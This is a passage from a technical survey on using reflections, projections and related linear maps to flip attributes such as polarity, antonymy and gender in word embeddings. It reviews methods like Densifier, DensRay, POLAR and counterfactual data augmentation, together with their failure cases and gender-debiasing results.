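The missing words needed special treatment because their only vectors came from ordinary text, which places *hot* and *cold* close together. The paper argues that an affine map cannot "tear space" to send them to opposite poles. An affine map can move any two distinct points as far apart as one likes, but it stretches every other difference along the same direction by the same factor. Separating thousands of pairs with different directions this way would magnify nearly everything. A reflection avoids this problem because it only has to swap *hot* and *cold*, which can stay as close together as they were.

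### A coordinate for polarity

Densifier, introduced by Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, starts from an ordinary embedding and rearranges it. It multiplies every word vector by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which preserves all distances and cosines, and chooses $Q$ so that one coordinate of the result shows whether a word is positive or negative. If $q$ is the row of $Q$ that produces this coordinate, the polarity of a word with vector $e_w$ is $q \cdot e_w$. The training objective is to find the $q$ of length 1 that maximises

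$$\alpha \sum_{\text{different labels}} |q\cdot(e_v - e_w)| \;-\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{same label}} |q\cdot(e_v - e_w)|.$$

The first sum pushes positive and negative words apart along the coordinate, and the second pulls words with the same label together. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two sums. Training improves $Q$ in small steps and, after each step, replaces it with the nearest orthogonal matrix. The labels come from lists of positive and negative words, so any positive word can be compared with any negative one, even if the two aren't opposites.

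The coordinate ranks words well by sentiment. On English words held back from training, its ranking agreed with a sentiment list with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.622, which means about 81% of word pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. Using more than one coordinate made almost no difference. In a test on words from Twitter, training on 39 positive and 38 negative words gave a $\tau$ of 0.627, compared with 0.654 for training on several large lists.

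Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, found that squaring the differences makes the small steps unnecessary. The objective of their version, DensRay, becomes

$$q^\top A\,q, \qquad A = \alpha_{\neq}\sum_{\text{different labels}} dd^\top - \alpha_{=}\sum_{\text{same label}} dd^\top, \qquad d = e_v - e_w,$$

and the best $q$ is the top eigenvector of $A$, just as the best mirror's normal was the top eigenvector of $S$.

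Let $\delta$ be the average positive vector minus the average negative one, and let the covariance matrices $C_+$ and $C_-$ describe how each group spreads around its average. Over all pairs with different labels, the mean of $dd^\top$ is $\delta\delta^\top + C_+ + C_-$. Over all pairs with the same label, including each word paired with itself, the mean is $C_+ + C_-$ if the groups are equally large. With equal weights, the covariance terms cancel, so $A$ is a multiple of $\delta\delta^\top$ and its top eigenvector is $\delta$ scaled to length 1.

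With balanced labels, then, DensRay returns the direction from the average negative word to the average positive word. If the list consists of pairs of opposites, this is also the direction of their average difference vector. The matrix $S$ depends on how the words are paired, but this direction does not.

Across eight tests in five languages, DensRay had an average $\tau$ of 0.581 and Densifier 0.580. A linear support vector machine, which fits the hyperplane with the widest gap between two groups, did slightly better at 0.618.

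### Minus one times *hate*

Rothe and Schütze (2016), in *Word Embedding Calculus in Meaningful Ultradense Subspaces*, used the polarity coordinate to edit words. Here $u = Qe$ is a word's rearranged vector (not a mirror's normal, as before), and $u_p$ is the same vector with every coordinate except polarity set to zero. Their two operations are

$$\text{antonym}(v) = \text{nearest word to } u - 2u_p, \qquad \text{neutral}(v) = \text{nearest word to } u - u_p.$$

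The first reverses the sign of the polarity coordinate and leaves the others unchanged, which the paper abbreviates to "−1 × hate = love". The second sets the polarity coordinate to zero, and the paper's example is *oleaginous* as a neutral word for *greasy*.

Undoing the rearrangement shows what the operations do in the original space:

$$Q^\top(u - 2u_p) = e - 2(q\cdot e)\,q, \qquad Q^\top(u - u_p) = e - (q\cdot e)\,q.$$

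These are the reflection and the projection for the hyperplane through the origin with normal $q$. Because $Q$ preserves cosines, the nearest word is the same in the original and transformed spaces. A third operation looks up the words nearest to $u + x\,u_p$ for every number $x$ and returns a spectrum of words from one pole to the other.

However, training does not ensure that the mirror, which is at zero, lies between the positive and negative words. The objective depends only on differences between vectors, so adding the same vector to every word could move them all to one side of zero without changing the objective. Suppose positive words have an average polarity of 0.5 and negative words 0.1. The coordinate would still rank them well, but reversing its sign would send a typical positive word to −0.5, far below the negative words. The mirror should be at 0.3, halfway between the averages.

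Looking up the word nearest the reflected vector can also fail. If a unit vector's polarity coordinate has magnitude 0.1, the cosine between the vector and its reflection is 0.98, so the nearest word will probably be the starting word. For their spectra, Rothe and Schütze multiplied the polarity coordinate by 30. This doesn't change the reflection, because stretching a coordinate and reversing its sign give the same result in either order, but it lowers the cosine to −0.80. The lookup then depends so heavily on polarity that it could return almost any word of the right polarity, so they also discarded words whose other coordinates differed too much from the starting word's.

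One of the resulting spectra, from a news corpus, runs *fall*, *winter*, *summer*, *spring*, *autumn*. The words at the two ends name the same season. Rothe and Schütze suggest that *autumn* scores as more positive than *fall* because it belongs to a higher register in American English. The coordinate can separate synonyms that differ only in tone, so moving a word along it doesn't necessarily produce its opposite.

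### What the tests measured

Rothe and Schütze first tested whether their coordinates help tell antonyms from synonyms. For each pair of words, they gave a classifier three cosines, computed from the polarity coordinate, from all the other coordinates and from the whole vector. The cosine of two single numbers is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs, so the first cosine shows only whether the words lie on the same side of the reflecting hyperplane.

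The classifier reached an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the previous best system. The data contain as many antonym pairs as synonym pairs, so labeling every pair as antonyms would give an F1 of 0.67, slightly higher than the earlier system's. Accuracy, calculated from the published precision and recall, rose from about 69% to about 80%. This is a real improvement, but the classifier is given both words of each pair, so the task does not involve finding one from the other.

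The second test used 35 spectra from a thesaurus, each a list of words ordered from one pole to its opposite. Rothe and Schütze compared this order with the order of the words' polarity coordinates, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. They also split each spectrum at the best point and averaged the correlations of the two parts.

| Spectrum | Whole spectrum | Split in two |
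|---|---|---|
| *beautiful* to *ugly* | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| *absent* to *present* | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| *fat* to *skinny* | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Average of all 35 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Neither test measures how often $u - 2u_p$ lands nearest to the right antonym. The closest to a direct test is Ishibashi's single mirror, which was fitted to antonym pairs and found a listed opposite for only 0.2% of words. His mirror had a different normal and his lookup gave polarity no extra weight, so the figure doesn't apply exactly here. But it does show that we can't infer how well a mirror exchanges words from respectable scores on classifying and ordering them.

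### *Fat* and *skinny*

The order from *fat* to *skinny* is hard to recover because both words are unfavourable and the words between them are more flattering, so polarity rises and then falls along the list. Splitting the list near the peak gives one half where polarity rises and one where it falls, which explains why the correlation improves from 0.13 to 0.67. Choosing the best of many splits would raise most correlations a little, but is unlikely to produce an increase this large.

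Reversing polarity can't exchange opposites whose polarities have the same sign. If *fat* has a polarity of −0.4 and *skinny* −0.3, the reflection sends *fat* to 0.4, further from *skinny* than before. Reflecting about −0.35 instead would swap their polarities, but it wouldn't work for *love* and *hate*, and it would move *fat* by only 0.1. Most of the difference between *fat* and *skinny* lies along some other direction. The same is true of opposites with no clear emotional tone, such as *north* and *south*.

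Part of speech doesn't fit on one coordinate either, because a coordinate has only two sides and nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs make four groups. Three dimensions would be enough to place four groups at equal distances from one another, but on development data Rothe and Schütze found that eight worked best. Their training labels came from data for a part-of-speech tagger, which probably distinguish more than four kinds of word. The edit is also no longer a sign change. To turn one word into a verb, it replaces the word's eight coordinates with those of a known verb:

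$$u_v - u_v^m + u_w^m,$$

where $m$ marks the part-of-speech coordinates, $v$ is the word to change and $w$ is the example. This found the right word in 44% of test analogies, compared with 26% for ordinary vector arithmetic. It isn't an exchange, though, because someone has to choose the target part of speech for every edit.

### An axis for every pair

If opposites differ in different respects, one remedy is to give each kind of opposition its own axis. POLAR, described by Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020) in *The POLAR Framework*, goes all the way and makes an axis from each of 1,468 antonym pairs. It takes the difference vectors $d_1, d_2, \dots$ of the pairs and rewrites every word vector as a weighted sum of them,

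$$v = \sum_j E_j\, d_j.$$

The weights $E_j$ are the word's new coordinates. They far outnumber the dimensions of $v$, and many different sets of weights reproduce $v$. POLAR uses the set with the smallest sum of squares.

POLAR is meant to make word vectors readable, and it does this fairly well. Mathew and colleagues showed people ten axes for each of 100 words, five that POLAR ranked highest for the word and five from the bottom half of its ranking. For 88% of the words, the axis people chose most often was one of POLAR's top five, compared with 50% expected by chance. POLAR also loses little information, since accuracy in classifying the sentiment of sentences changed from 81.6% to 82.1% when it was applied to word2vec.

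These coordinates are unsuitable for flipping, and Mathew and colleagues don't attempt it. Reversing the weight $E_j$ on axis $d_j$ changes the vector by $-2E_j d_j$. Recomputing the weights then gives $(1 - 2h_j)E_j$ instead of $-E_j$, where $h_j$ measures, from 0 to 1, how independent axis $j$ is of the others. The values of $h_j$ add up to the dimension of the space, so with 300 dimensions and 1,468 axes they average 0.20. At that average, a flipped coordinate keeps its sign and 59% of its size, because many other axes overlap with the reversed one. The flip would be exact with 300 or fewer independent axes, but the calculation becomes numerically unstable close to 300, and Mathew and colleagues left that region out of their results.

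Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built 28 axes such as kind–cruel and soft–hard, each averaged from ten antonym pairs. They used the embedding matrices of language models, which are tables of fixed vectors like word2vec's. Words' positions on the axes correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7. But the axes aren't independent. Three components account for 40–55% of the variation across all 28, and the largest is close to good–bad.

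This overlap matters for editing. If $q$ and $r$ are unit vectors along two axes, then reflecting $v$ along $q$ changes its position on the other axis by

$$r\cdot\text{Ref}(v) - r\cdot v = -2\,(q\cdot v)(q\cdot r).$$

When the cosine $q \cdot r$ is 0.3, the word moves 30% as far along the second axis as along the first. Kozlowski and colleagues observed a similar side effect with shifts. Moving *winter* towards *beautiful* made a model more likely to call winter *kind*, and such effects grew with the cosine between the two axes. Making the axes orthogonal would prevent this, but a transformation designed to do so lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%.

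### Do opposites share any direction?

Xie and Zeng (2021), in *A Mixture-of-Experts Model for Antonym-Synonym Discrimination*, assume that antonyms differ in only a few dimensions, which vary across the space. Their model contains up to 256 small classifiers, each of which reduces the two word vectors to a few numbers. The sum of the two vectors, and so the pair's midpoint, determines each classifier's weight. Four numbers per classifier worked best, and accuracy generally rose with the number of classifiers. The best models reached an F1 of 0.87 to 0.91, but only 0.75 to 0.81 when no word appeared in both the training and the test data.

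We would expect that pattern if *hot* and *cold* needed a different mirror from *fat* and *skinny*. The evidence is indirect because the model only classifies pairs, and some of its gains may come from flexibility unrelated to local directions.

Luisto trained linear classifiers to distinguish antonyms from synonyms by their difference vectors. They scored between 47% and 52% in five embeddings, no better than guessing, but this doesn't show that antonym differences lack a common direction. Antonyms have no fixed order, so *hot* − *cold* is as good an example as *cold* − *hot*, and a linear classifier's scores for $d$ and $-d$ have the same average whatever $d$ is. It would therefore fail even if every antonym difference were the same vector or its negative. Small neural networks, which don't have this limitation, scored 64% to 85% on words they hadn't seen in training.

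In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) report that a linear classifier recognised up to 98% of antonym pairs from the internal states of Llama 3.1, a language model. For that result, the classifier used the average state for a sentence containing both words, such as "The word happy relates to sad". The model can compare the two words while processing the sentence, so the result doesn't imply that *happy* and *sad* lie on opposite sides of a hyperplane in the embedding.

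A map that works on meaning may also be unable to determine which word is the expected antonym. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) found that fixed word vectors did better on antonymy than three language models, and suggests that antonymy is partly a relation between particular words. For example, *little* and *small* both mean the opposite of *big*, so a reflection that got the meaning exactly right could still return the one missing from a list of antonyms.

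### Adding *not*

Negation also reverses meaning, and text embeddings, which give a whole sentence one vector, handle it poorly for much the same reason that word embeddings struggle with antonyms. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) examined pairs of sentences that people had rated as nearly or completely equivalent. In 23% of these pairs, the embeddings placed the original sentence closer to its own negation than to the equivalent sentence.

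The information is present but has little weight. Cao multiplied each coordinate by a factor based on how much it helped separate paraphrases from negations. This raised average accuracy from 59% to 75% on a test that requires choosing the right paraphrase from three sentences with negations and antonyms. Like multiplying polarity by 30, this reweighting changes which vectors count as near without adding anything to them. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrains the embedding model on contrasting examples written by a language model.

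Reweighting doesn't reveal whether *not* acts as a reflection or a shift. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) provides more evidence by subtracting the vector of "X" from the vector of "not X" in a model that matches text with images. The differences had an average cosine of 0.62 with one another, so if we scale them to equal length, about 62% of their squared length lies along a shared direction. The corresponding figure for Ishibashi's gender pairs in word2vec was about 15%.

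If *not* reflected phrases between opposites, it would move "not good" towards *bad* and "not bad" towards *good*, so the two changes would point in opposite directions. A shift explains changes that mostly point the same way much better. The test covered things that an image may or may not contain, few of which have opposites, so adjectives might behave differently. But if *not* does add roughly the same vector each time, a second *not* would move the phrase further from its starting point, although two negations ought to cancel.

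## What goes wrong when a word has no stable counterpart?

Attribute transfer assumes that every word either has exactly one counterpart or should stay unchanged. Antonyms often break this assumption, as do many words for people, animals and places. Many causes of these failures are visible in the vectors or the word list before anyone fits a mirror.

### Actors who are women

In many English gender pairs, the male word often covers both sexes. One example is *actor* and *actress*, the pair that led Ishibashi and colleagues to use more than one mirror. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* notes that the plain form refers by default to the dominant group, while the female form has a marker such as *-ess*.

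When a word is used for both men and women, reflection can fail to map it onto its counterpart. Suppose male words lie at −1 and female words at 1 along the normal to the mirror, which is at 0, and that a word's position is the average over its uses. If a quarter of the uses of *actor* refer to women, the word lies at −0.5. The midpoint between *actor* and *actress* is therefore at 0.25, off the mirror. Reflection sends *actor* to 0.5, short of *actress*, and *actress* to −1, beyond *actor*.

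This offset makes one half of the exchange harder and the other half easier. Let $d = t - x$ be the pair's difference, $g$ its component along the normal (pointing from $x$ to $t$), and $h$ the midpoint's distance from the mirror, positive on the side of $t$. The reflection of $x$ lies closer to $t$ than to $x$ only if

$$\|d\|^2 < 2g(g - 2h),$$

and for the return trip from $t$ the minus sign becomes a plus. With $h = 0$, both words need the cosine of 0.71 between difference and normal that applied earlier. In the example, $g$ is 1.5 and $h$ is 0.25, so *actor* needs a cosine above 0.87 and *actress* only 0.61. If *actor* were completely neutral, it would lie on the mirror and never move.

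In Google's word2vec vectors, *male* and *female* both lie on the female side of the gender direction, though *female* lies further along it. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* suggests that phrases such as *male nurse* might be responsible. Reflecting the vectors across the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to this direction would move both words to the male side.

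The same paper's remedy, called equalising, gives the two words in a pair the same vector except for equal and opposite components along the gender direction. A mirror through the origin then swaps them exactly, but someone has to list the pair first. A word-dependent mirror needs no such list when it edits a word, and in one of Ishibashi and colleagues' examples it turned "the rich actor" into "the rich actress". Anyone keeping a single mirror can at least drop such pairs from the training list, so that they don't worsen its fit to the others.

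### One spelling, several meanings

*Grandfather* is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", and *grandmother* is not. Because all the uses of a word share one vector, the difference between the two vectors reflects legal usage as well as gender. *Man* has a similar problem, since it can also be an exclamation, a verb or a word for people in general. The difference vectors for such pairs should have unusually low cosines with those for other gendered pairs. Rare words can also produce low cosines because their counts are noisy, so it helps to check a word's nearest neighbours before concluding that a second meaning is the cause.

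"Grandfather" has a legal sense, as in "to grandfather a regulation", that "grandmother" lacks. Equalising the pair would remove this distinction, along with every other difference between the two words except gender. For this reason, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* also offers a softer correction, with a parameter that controls how much of the original embedding to keep.

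The direction is simpler to fit on words with one meaning. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of a Dutch version of the language model BERT, uses only unambiguous word forms. BERT's vectors depend on context, but the paper warns that even examples filtered by part of speech can vary in ways unrelated to gender.

Choosing better training words doesn't help when the word being edited is itself ambiguous. In an example from Ishibashi's thesis, the number edit turned "want to visit the science museum" into "want to visits the science museums". *Visits* is the right plural of the noun *visit*, but *visit* is a verb in this sentence.

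### More than one right answer

*Her* corresponds to *him* in "I saw her" and to *his* in "her book". No involution can handle both. Suppose an involution $f$ sends two words to the same place, so that $f(x) = f(y)$. Applying $f$ again gives

$$x = f(f(x)) = f(f(y)) = y,$$

so the two words were the same word all along. An involution is therefore one-to-one, and if it sends *him* to *her*, it must send *his* somewhere else.

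*His* also has two partners, *her* and *hers*, because "his book" becomes "her book" but "the book is his" becomes "the book is hers". The pronouns form a chain, *him*–*her*–*his*–*hers*, and an involution can keep at most two of its three links. Keeping *him*–*her* and *his*–*hers* turns "her book" into "him book".

The nearest-word lookup relaxes this slightly, because *her* may be the nearest word to the reflections of both *him* and *his*, even though those reflections are different points. But the reflection of *her* has only one nearest word, so at most three of the four edits between *her* and these two words can succeed. During fitting, the total squared error for *her* is smallest when its reflection lands halfway between *him* and *his*. With any mirror, that total is at least half the squared distance between *him* and *his*.

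This problem appears in the word list when the same word is in two pairs. One can delete a pair or, as Ishibashi does for antonyms, accept several answers. Accepting more answers helps only if the output is one of them. For *rely*, the accepted answers are *suspect* and *distrust*, but the word-dependent mirror returned *independent*. For *starve*, they are *give* and *feed*, but it returned *encourage*.

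### Words without a partner

*Beard* and *uterus* are each associated with one sex, and neither has a counterpart for the other. A gender edit should presumably leave *beard* unchanged, but if *beard* is as far from the hyperplane on the male side as *king*, reflection moves both words by the same distance. There may be no sensible word near the result for *beard*. The lookup could return the original word whenever the highest cosine similarity is below a threshold, which would catch some of these cases.

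Capitals and countries have the same problem on a larger scale, because most cities are not capitals. This edit should leave *Sydney* unchanged, but *Sydney* appears in similar contexts to *Canberra*, so a map that sends *Canberra* to *Australia* will probably send *Sydney* there too. In the other direction, the map sends *Australia* somewhere among Australian cities. Ishibashi's word-dependent mirror returned *Sydney* for *Australia* and *Montreal* for *Canada*. The stability test was unlikely to reveal the problem with *Sydney* because its invariant words were a random sample.

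Reflection with a single mirror still did better on capitals and countries than on any other kind of pair, because reflection depends only on where the vectors lie. But there is little reason to use one map for both directions of a relation like this, since cities are easy to tell from countries. A separate map for each direction would work, and a list could be used to exclude non-capitals.

### Wrong place or wrong word?

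Ishibashi sorted the failures into unchanged words, words whose attribute had flipped but which were still wrong, and everything else. For the word-dependent mirror in word2vec, flipped but wrong words made up 12% of the failures for gender, 36% for number, 62.5% for capitals and 10% for antonyms. These are some of the wrong outputs:

| Edit | Input | Expected | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | *stepbrother* | *stepsister* | *stepmother* |
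| Gender | *emperor* | *empress* | *goddess* |
| Gender | *mare* | *stallion* | *gelding* |
| Number | *gulls* | *gull* | *heron* |
| Number | *visa* | *visas* | *passports* |
| Capital and country | *Hungary* | *Budapest* | *Bucharest* |
| Capital and country | *London* | *England* | *Britain* |
| Antonyms | *unhelpful* | *helpful* | *sensible* |

Some of these are hardly errors, since London is also the capital of Britain. In the horse example, English has three common words, but the test allows for only two. A gelding is a castrated male horse, so the edit did change the animal's sex, though Ishibashi counts it under "everything else".

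The rest could go wrong at either of two steps. The reflection may land far from the target, or it may land close to the target but closer still to another word. If $e$ is the error, meaning the edited vector minus the target $t$, then another word $r$ is nearer than the target when

$$e\cdot(r-t) > \tfrac{1}{2}\|r-t\|^2.$$

A nearest-neighbour search will still return the target word if the error is shorter than half the distance from the target to its nearest neighbour. An error that is harmless for an isolated word can therefore make the search return the wrong word when the target has close neighbours.

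*Stepmother* and *passports* look like near misses of this kind, while *goddess* looks more like a failure of the reflection because it loses the emperor's rank. This is a guess from the words alone, and testing it would require recording the length of the error relative to the distance between the counterparts, along with the target's rank in the lookup. In Ishibashi's 2019 gender test, the target came second or third in four of the word-dependent mirror's 13 failures. A better lookup, such as one that considers only words of the right kind, might correct those four but would do little for the other nine.

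### Swapping words in text

Researchers who rewrite text to balance training data have run into the same problems, though they don't use vectors. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each training sentence with the gendered words swapped. For example, "The doctor ran because he is late" is copied with *she* in place of *he*. The dictionary of pairs includes *actor* and *actress*, and part-of-speech labels determine whether *her* becomes *him* or *his*. Words that refer to a named person are not swapped, since *Queen Elizabeth* should not become *King Elizabeth*.

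When the method was applied to a program that works out which words in a text refer to the same person, the program's measured gender bias fell by 66%, while its F1 score barely changed, from 67.2 to 67.4.

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out a drawback of the exception for named people in *It's All in the Name*. A passage about Tom containing "he is a successful and powerful executive" appears unchanged in both copies, which strengthens the link between *he* and *executive*. They propose swapping first names too.

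Names have no natural counterparts, so Hall Maudslay and colleagues constructed some from US Social Security records, which count how many boys and girls received each name. Matching names by frequency alone could pair *Taylor*, which both sexes use, with *John*. Matching them only by how strongly they lean to one sex could pair the common *James* with the rare *Sybil*. So they used both. For a male name with $m_1$ male and $f_1$ female bearers, and a female name with $m_2$ and $f_2$, the squared distance is

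$$(m_1 - f_2)^2 + (f_1 - m_2)^2.$$

An algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing of the 2,500 most frequent names of each sex that minimises the total distance.

This is a reflection, although the paper doesn't describe it that way. If we plot each name at $(m, f)$, exchanging the two coordinates reflects it across the diagonal where both counts are equal. The formula measures how far each male name lies from the mirror image of a female name. The pairing replaces the nearest-word lookup and gives every name exactly one partner, so swapping twice always returns the original name. The same idea could help with word vectors, but it requires separate lists of male and female words, which attribute transfer was supposed to avoid.

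Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swapped a random half of the documents instead of duplicating the corpus, because duplication makes almost every word count even. They trained word2vec on news text and on Wikipedia and compared the results with those of earlier methods. Three findings stand out:

- With names swapped, words with a gender stereotype clustered by gender 58% less in the news vectors and 39% less in the Wikipedia vectors. A classifier could still recover the original gender association of 88.9% of such words in Wikipedia.
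- In the news vectors, a measure of the stereotype linking men with maths and women with art fell from 1.32 to −0.19, against 0.96 with the exception for named people. For careers and family it fell only from 1.74 to 1.45.
- Projecting out the gender direction reduced these direct associations slightly more, but it damaged legitimate gender analogies such as *boy* to *girl* as *nephew* to *niece*. The error rate in the news vectors rose from 9.3% to at least 27.1%, while swapping text lowered it.

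The word pairs remained a weak point. Hall Maudslay and colleagues warn that swapping *manager* with *manageress* preserves a male reading of *manager*, a word that has become neutral. They also mention *breastfeed*, which has no counterpart, and the two spellings *mum* and *mom*.

### When the rest of the sentence has to change

In Spanish, "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" means that the German engineer, a man, is very skilled. For a woman, four of the six words change: "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". *Alemán* has an obvious counterpart in *alemana*, but whether to use it depends on the noun. In "el coche alemán", the German car, *alemán* should stay as it is. A map that receives only the vector of *alemán* can't produce both results.

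Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, therefore edit whole sentences, in four steps:

1. Parse the sentence to find out which words depend on which.
2. Change the gender of one noun.
3. Choose new grammatical tags for the other words.
4. Spell out each word in its new form.

The model for the third step scores how well the tags of linked words agree and gives a bonus for every tag that stays the same, so it favours the fewest changes that restore agreement. On 136 Spanish sentences that native speakers had rewritten, the method got 90% of the word forms right, compared with 86% for simple agreement rules. On 111 Hebrew sentences, it got 87%, compared with 84%. In Spanish, about 93% of its tag changes were correct, but it made only 74% of the needed changes.

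Some of the missing changes involve nouns joined by *and*. When *ingeniero* becomes *ingeniera* in "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and writer), *escritor* may stay masculine, because two joined nouns can refer to different people. Even so, language models trained on the rewritten text showed 2.5 times less gender stereotyping on average across four languages.

Another option is to swap the words in English and let a translation program handle the agreement, as *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) proposes. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) reports poor results from this approach, because the translation programs had the same bias that the new data were meant to correct. An inflection model was unreliable too, doing badly on words such as *el* and *la* and often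 leaving the name of the profession unchanged.

In languages with grammatical gender, most nouns don't refer to people. *Mesa*, the Spanish word for table, is feminine and has no masculine counterpart. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) separates grammatical gender from semantic gender. It measures how far each Spanish or French noun lies along a male–female direction, and uses this to weight the nouns when estimating the grammatical gender direction. *Ingeniero* and *ingeniera* differ in both grammatical and semantic gender, so a reflection fitted to such pairs would mix the two attributes.

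### More than two genders

Reflection across a hyperplane allows only two sides and requires them to be symmetrical. Calado, in *Some Myths About Bias*, criticises word-vector methods for idealising the relations between genders as symmetrical. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, add that pronouns don't correspond one-to-one to genders. Nonbinary people may use *they*, *he*, *she*, newer pronouns such as *xe* and *ze*, or several sets.

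Embeddings have little data on newer gender terms. Dev and colleagues counted over 15 million uses of *he* and 4.8 million of *she* in English Wikipedia, but only 4,500 of *xe*. Even then, *xe* was mostly the name of an organisation, and *ze* was mostly a Polish word. In GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, the nearest neighbours of *xe* were fragments such as *xa* and *gtx*. *Man* and *woman* had cosine similarities of 0.81 and 0.79 with *doctor*, while *nonbinary* had 0.04.

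A gender edit may well leave a word with a poorly trained vector unchanged, just as almost any mirror leaves most words unchanged. The stability score would count this as a success, even though it doesn't measure whether the embedding represents the word's meaning.

A third value doesn't fit an involution well, because an involution can exchange two of the three values but must leave the third fixed. If the values lie at equal distances from one another, the mirror between any two passes through the third. The mirror that exchanges *he* and *she* then leaves *they* unchanged, and turning *he* into *they* requires a second mirror, which someone has to choose. Dev and colleagues also object to putting all nonbinary genders into a single third category, and they doubt that discrete categories suit gender at all, an objection that adding more mirrors wouldn't address.

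An embedding may still look binary, because its training text often treats gender as binary. In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) gave 16 language models openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and compared the probabilities of different continuations. Most models associated *man* and *woman* with sex characteristics, and larger models did so more strongly. Some models consistently gave words such as *nonbinary* and *genderqueer* lower probabilities than unrelated nouns. A reflection could therefore fit the vectors well and still describe people's gender poorly.

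Most research on gender bias treats gender as binary anyway. Hafner and colleagues report that over 93% of the 176 articles surveyed in Devinney, Björklund and Björklund's *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research* (2022) did so. Researchers who use the binary often acknowledge its problems. Ishibashi and colleagues acknowledge that gendered words can be socially problematic and say they use them only as an example. Hall Maudslay and colleagues list the binary as a limitation of every method they compare.

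A better defence rests on the distinction in *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) between words that have a gender by definition, such as *sister*, and words that have one only by stereotype, such as *nurse*. If the attribute is a property of the first kind of word, mapping *king* and *queen* to each other implies nothing about how many genders people have. The defence is weaker for names, which Veloso and Schütze also treat as gendered by definition, though they admit this can be inaccurate. It also doesn't cover using the edit to rewrite sentences about real people.

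### Checks before fitting a mirror

Most of these problems are easy to detect. The first check is for a word that appears in two pairs, since no involution can satisfy both.

The next step is to subtract the word vectors in each pair, always in the same order, and compute the cosine between each difference and the average of all the others. If most cosines are well below 0.71, a single reflection will leave most words nearest to themselves. If only a few are low, the words in those pairs may have second meanings.

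The spread of the midpoints can be measured along the same average direction. If they vary by more than half the typical difference between counterparts, reflecting a word in that direction tends to leave it farther from its counterpart than it was before. One midpoint far from the rest suggests an asymmetric pair like *actor* and *actress*. To avoid overfitting, the direction must be computed from pairs other than the ones being tested.

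The distance test doesn't require a direction, but it should use the original vectors, before they are scaled to length 1. If the distances *king*–*man* and *queen*–*woman* match but *king*–*woman* and *queen*–*man* don't, a displaced midpoint is a likely cause.

Random words lie close to almost any mirror, so the invariant words should be difficult ones, such as *flight attendant* and *beard* for gender or *Sydney* for capitals. A difficult word about as far from the mirror as *king* or *queen* will move about as far as they do.

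## Does one hyperplane hold everything an embedding encodes about an attribute?

Removing a single direction from word vectors is enough to stop a linear classifier from learning gender from them. Classifiers with curved decision boundaries still recover gender from the remaining dimensions. Researchers have had to remove more than half of the dimensions of a GloVe embedding to stop these classifiers as well.

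### Separating, erasing and exchanging

A hyperplane separates the two values of an attribute such as gender if all the male words lie on one side and all the female words on the other. It erases the attribute if projecting every word onto it leaves no way to tell male words from female words. It exchanges counterparts if reflection across it turns each word into its partner.

If reflection across a hyperplane swaps each word exactly with its counterpart, projecting those words onto the hyperplane erases the attribute from them, because mirror images project to the same point. But the hyperplane may not separate the attribute's two values. For example, if *man* and *hen* are at −1 and *woman* and *rooster* are at 1, reflection about zero swaps both pairs, yet each side has one male and one female word.

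Even if a hyperplane separates male words from female ones, projecting onto it may not remove all the gender information, and reflecting across it may not turn a word into its counterpart. Suppose *man* is at (1, 3), *king* at (1, 5), *woman* at (−1, 0) and *queen* at (−1, 2). The vertical line through the origin separates the male words from the female ones. Projecting onto that line leaves only the second coordinate, which is 3 and 5 for the male words and 0 and 2 for the female ones, so a cut at 2.5 still separates them. Reflecting across the line sends *man* to (−1, 3), which is closer to *queen* than to *woman*.

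The problem is the direction in which the words cross the line. Both difference vectors are (2, 3). If each word moves parallel to (2, 3) until it reaches the line, *man* and *woman* meet at (0, 1.5) and *king* and *queen* at (0, 3.5), which erases gender completely. Moving each word twice as far is an oblique reflection, and it swaps the words in each pair exactly. A line that separates the words therefore only partly determines the edit, because the direction in which to move them is a separate choice.

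In real embeddings, it is far easier to separate words by gender with a hyperplane than to swap them for their opposite-gender counterparts by reflection. The hyperplane halfway between *she* and *he* put 92% of words gendered by definition on the correct side, while reflection across the best single hyperplanes swapped less than a quarter of gender words.

### Neutralise and equalise

The debiasing method in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* uses one gender direction $g$ of length 1, the leading component of its ten difference vectors. Words without a gender by definition go through a step called neutralise:

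$$w \;\mapsto\; \frac{w - (w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w - (w\cdot g)\,g\|}.$$

This projects the vector onto the hyperplane through the origin with normal $g$. The division restores the vector to length 1 and keeps it on the hyperplane.

Most words barely move. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with $g$ was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for a random direction in 300 dimensions. Removing the component along $g$ from a word with a cosine of 0.08 reduces its squared length by only 0.6%.

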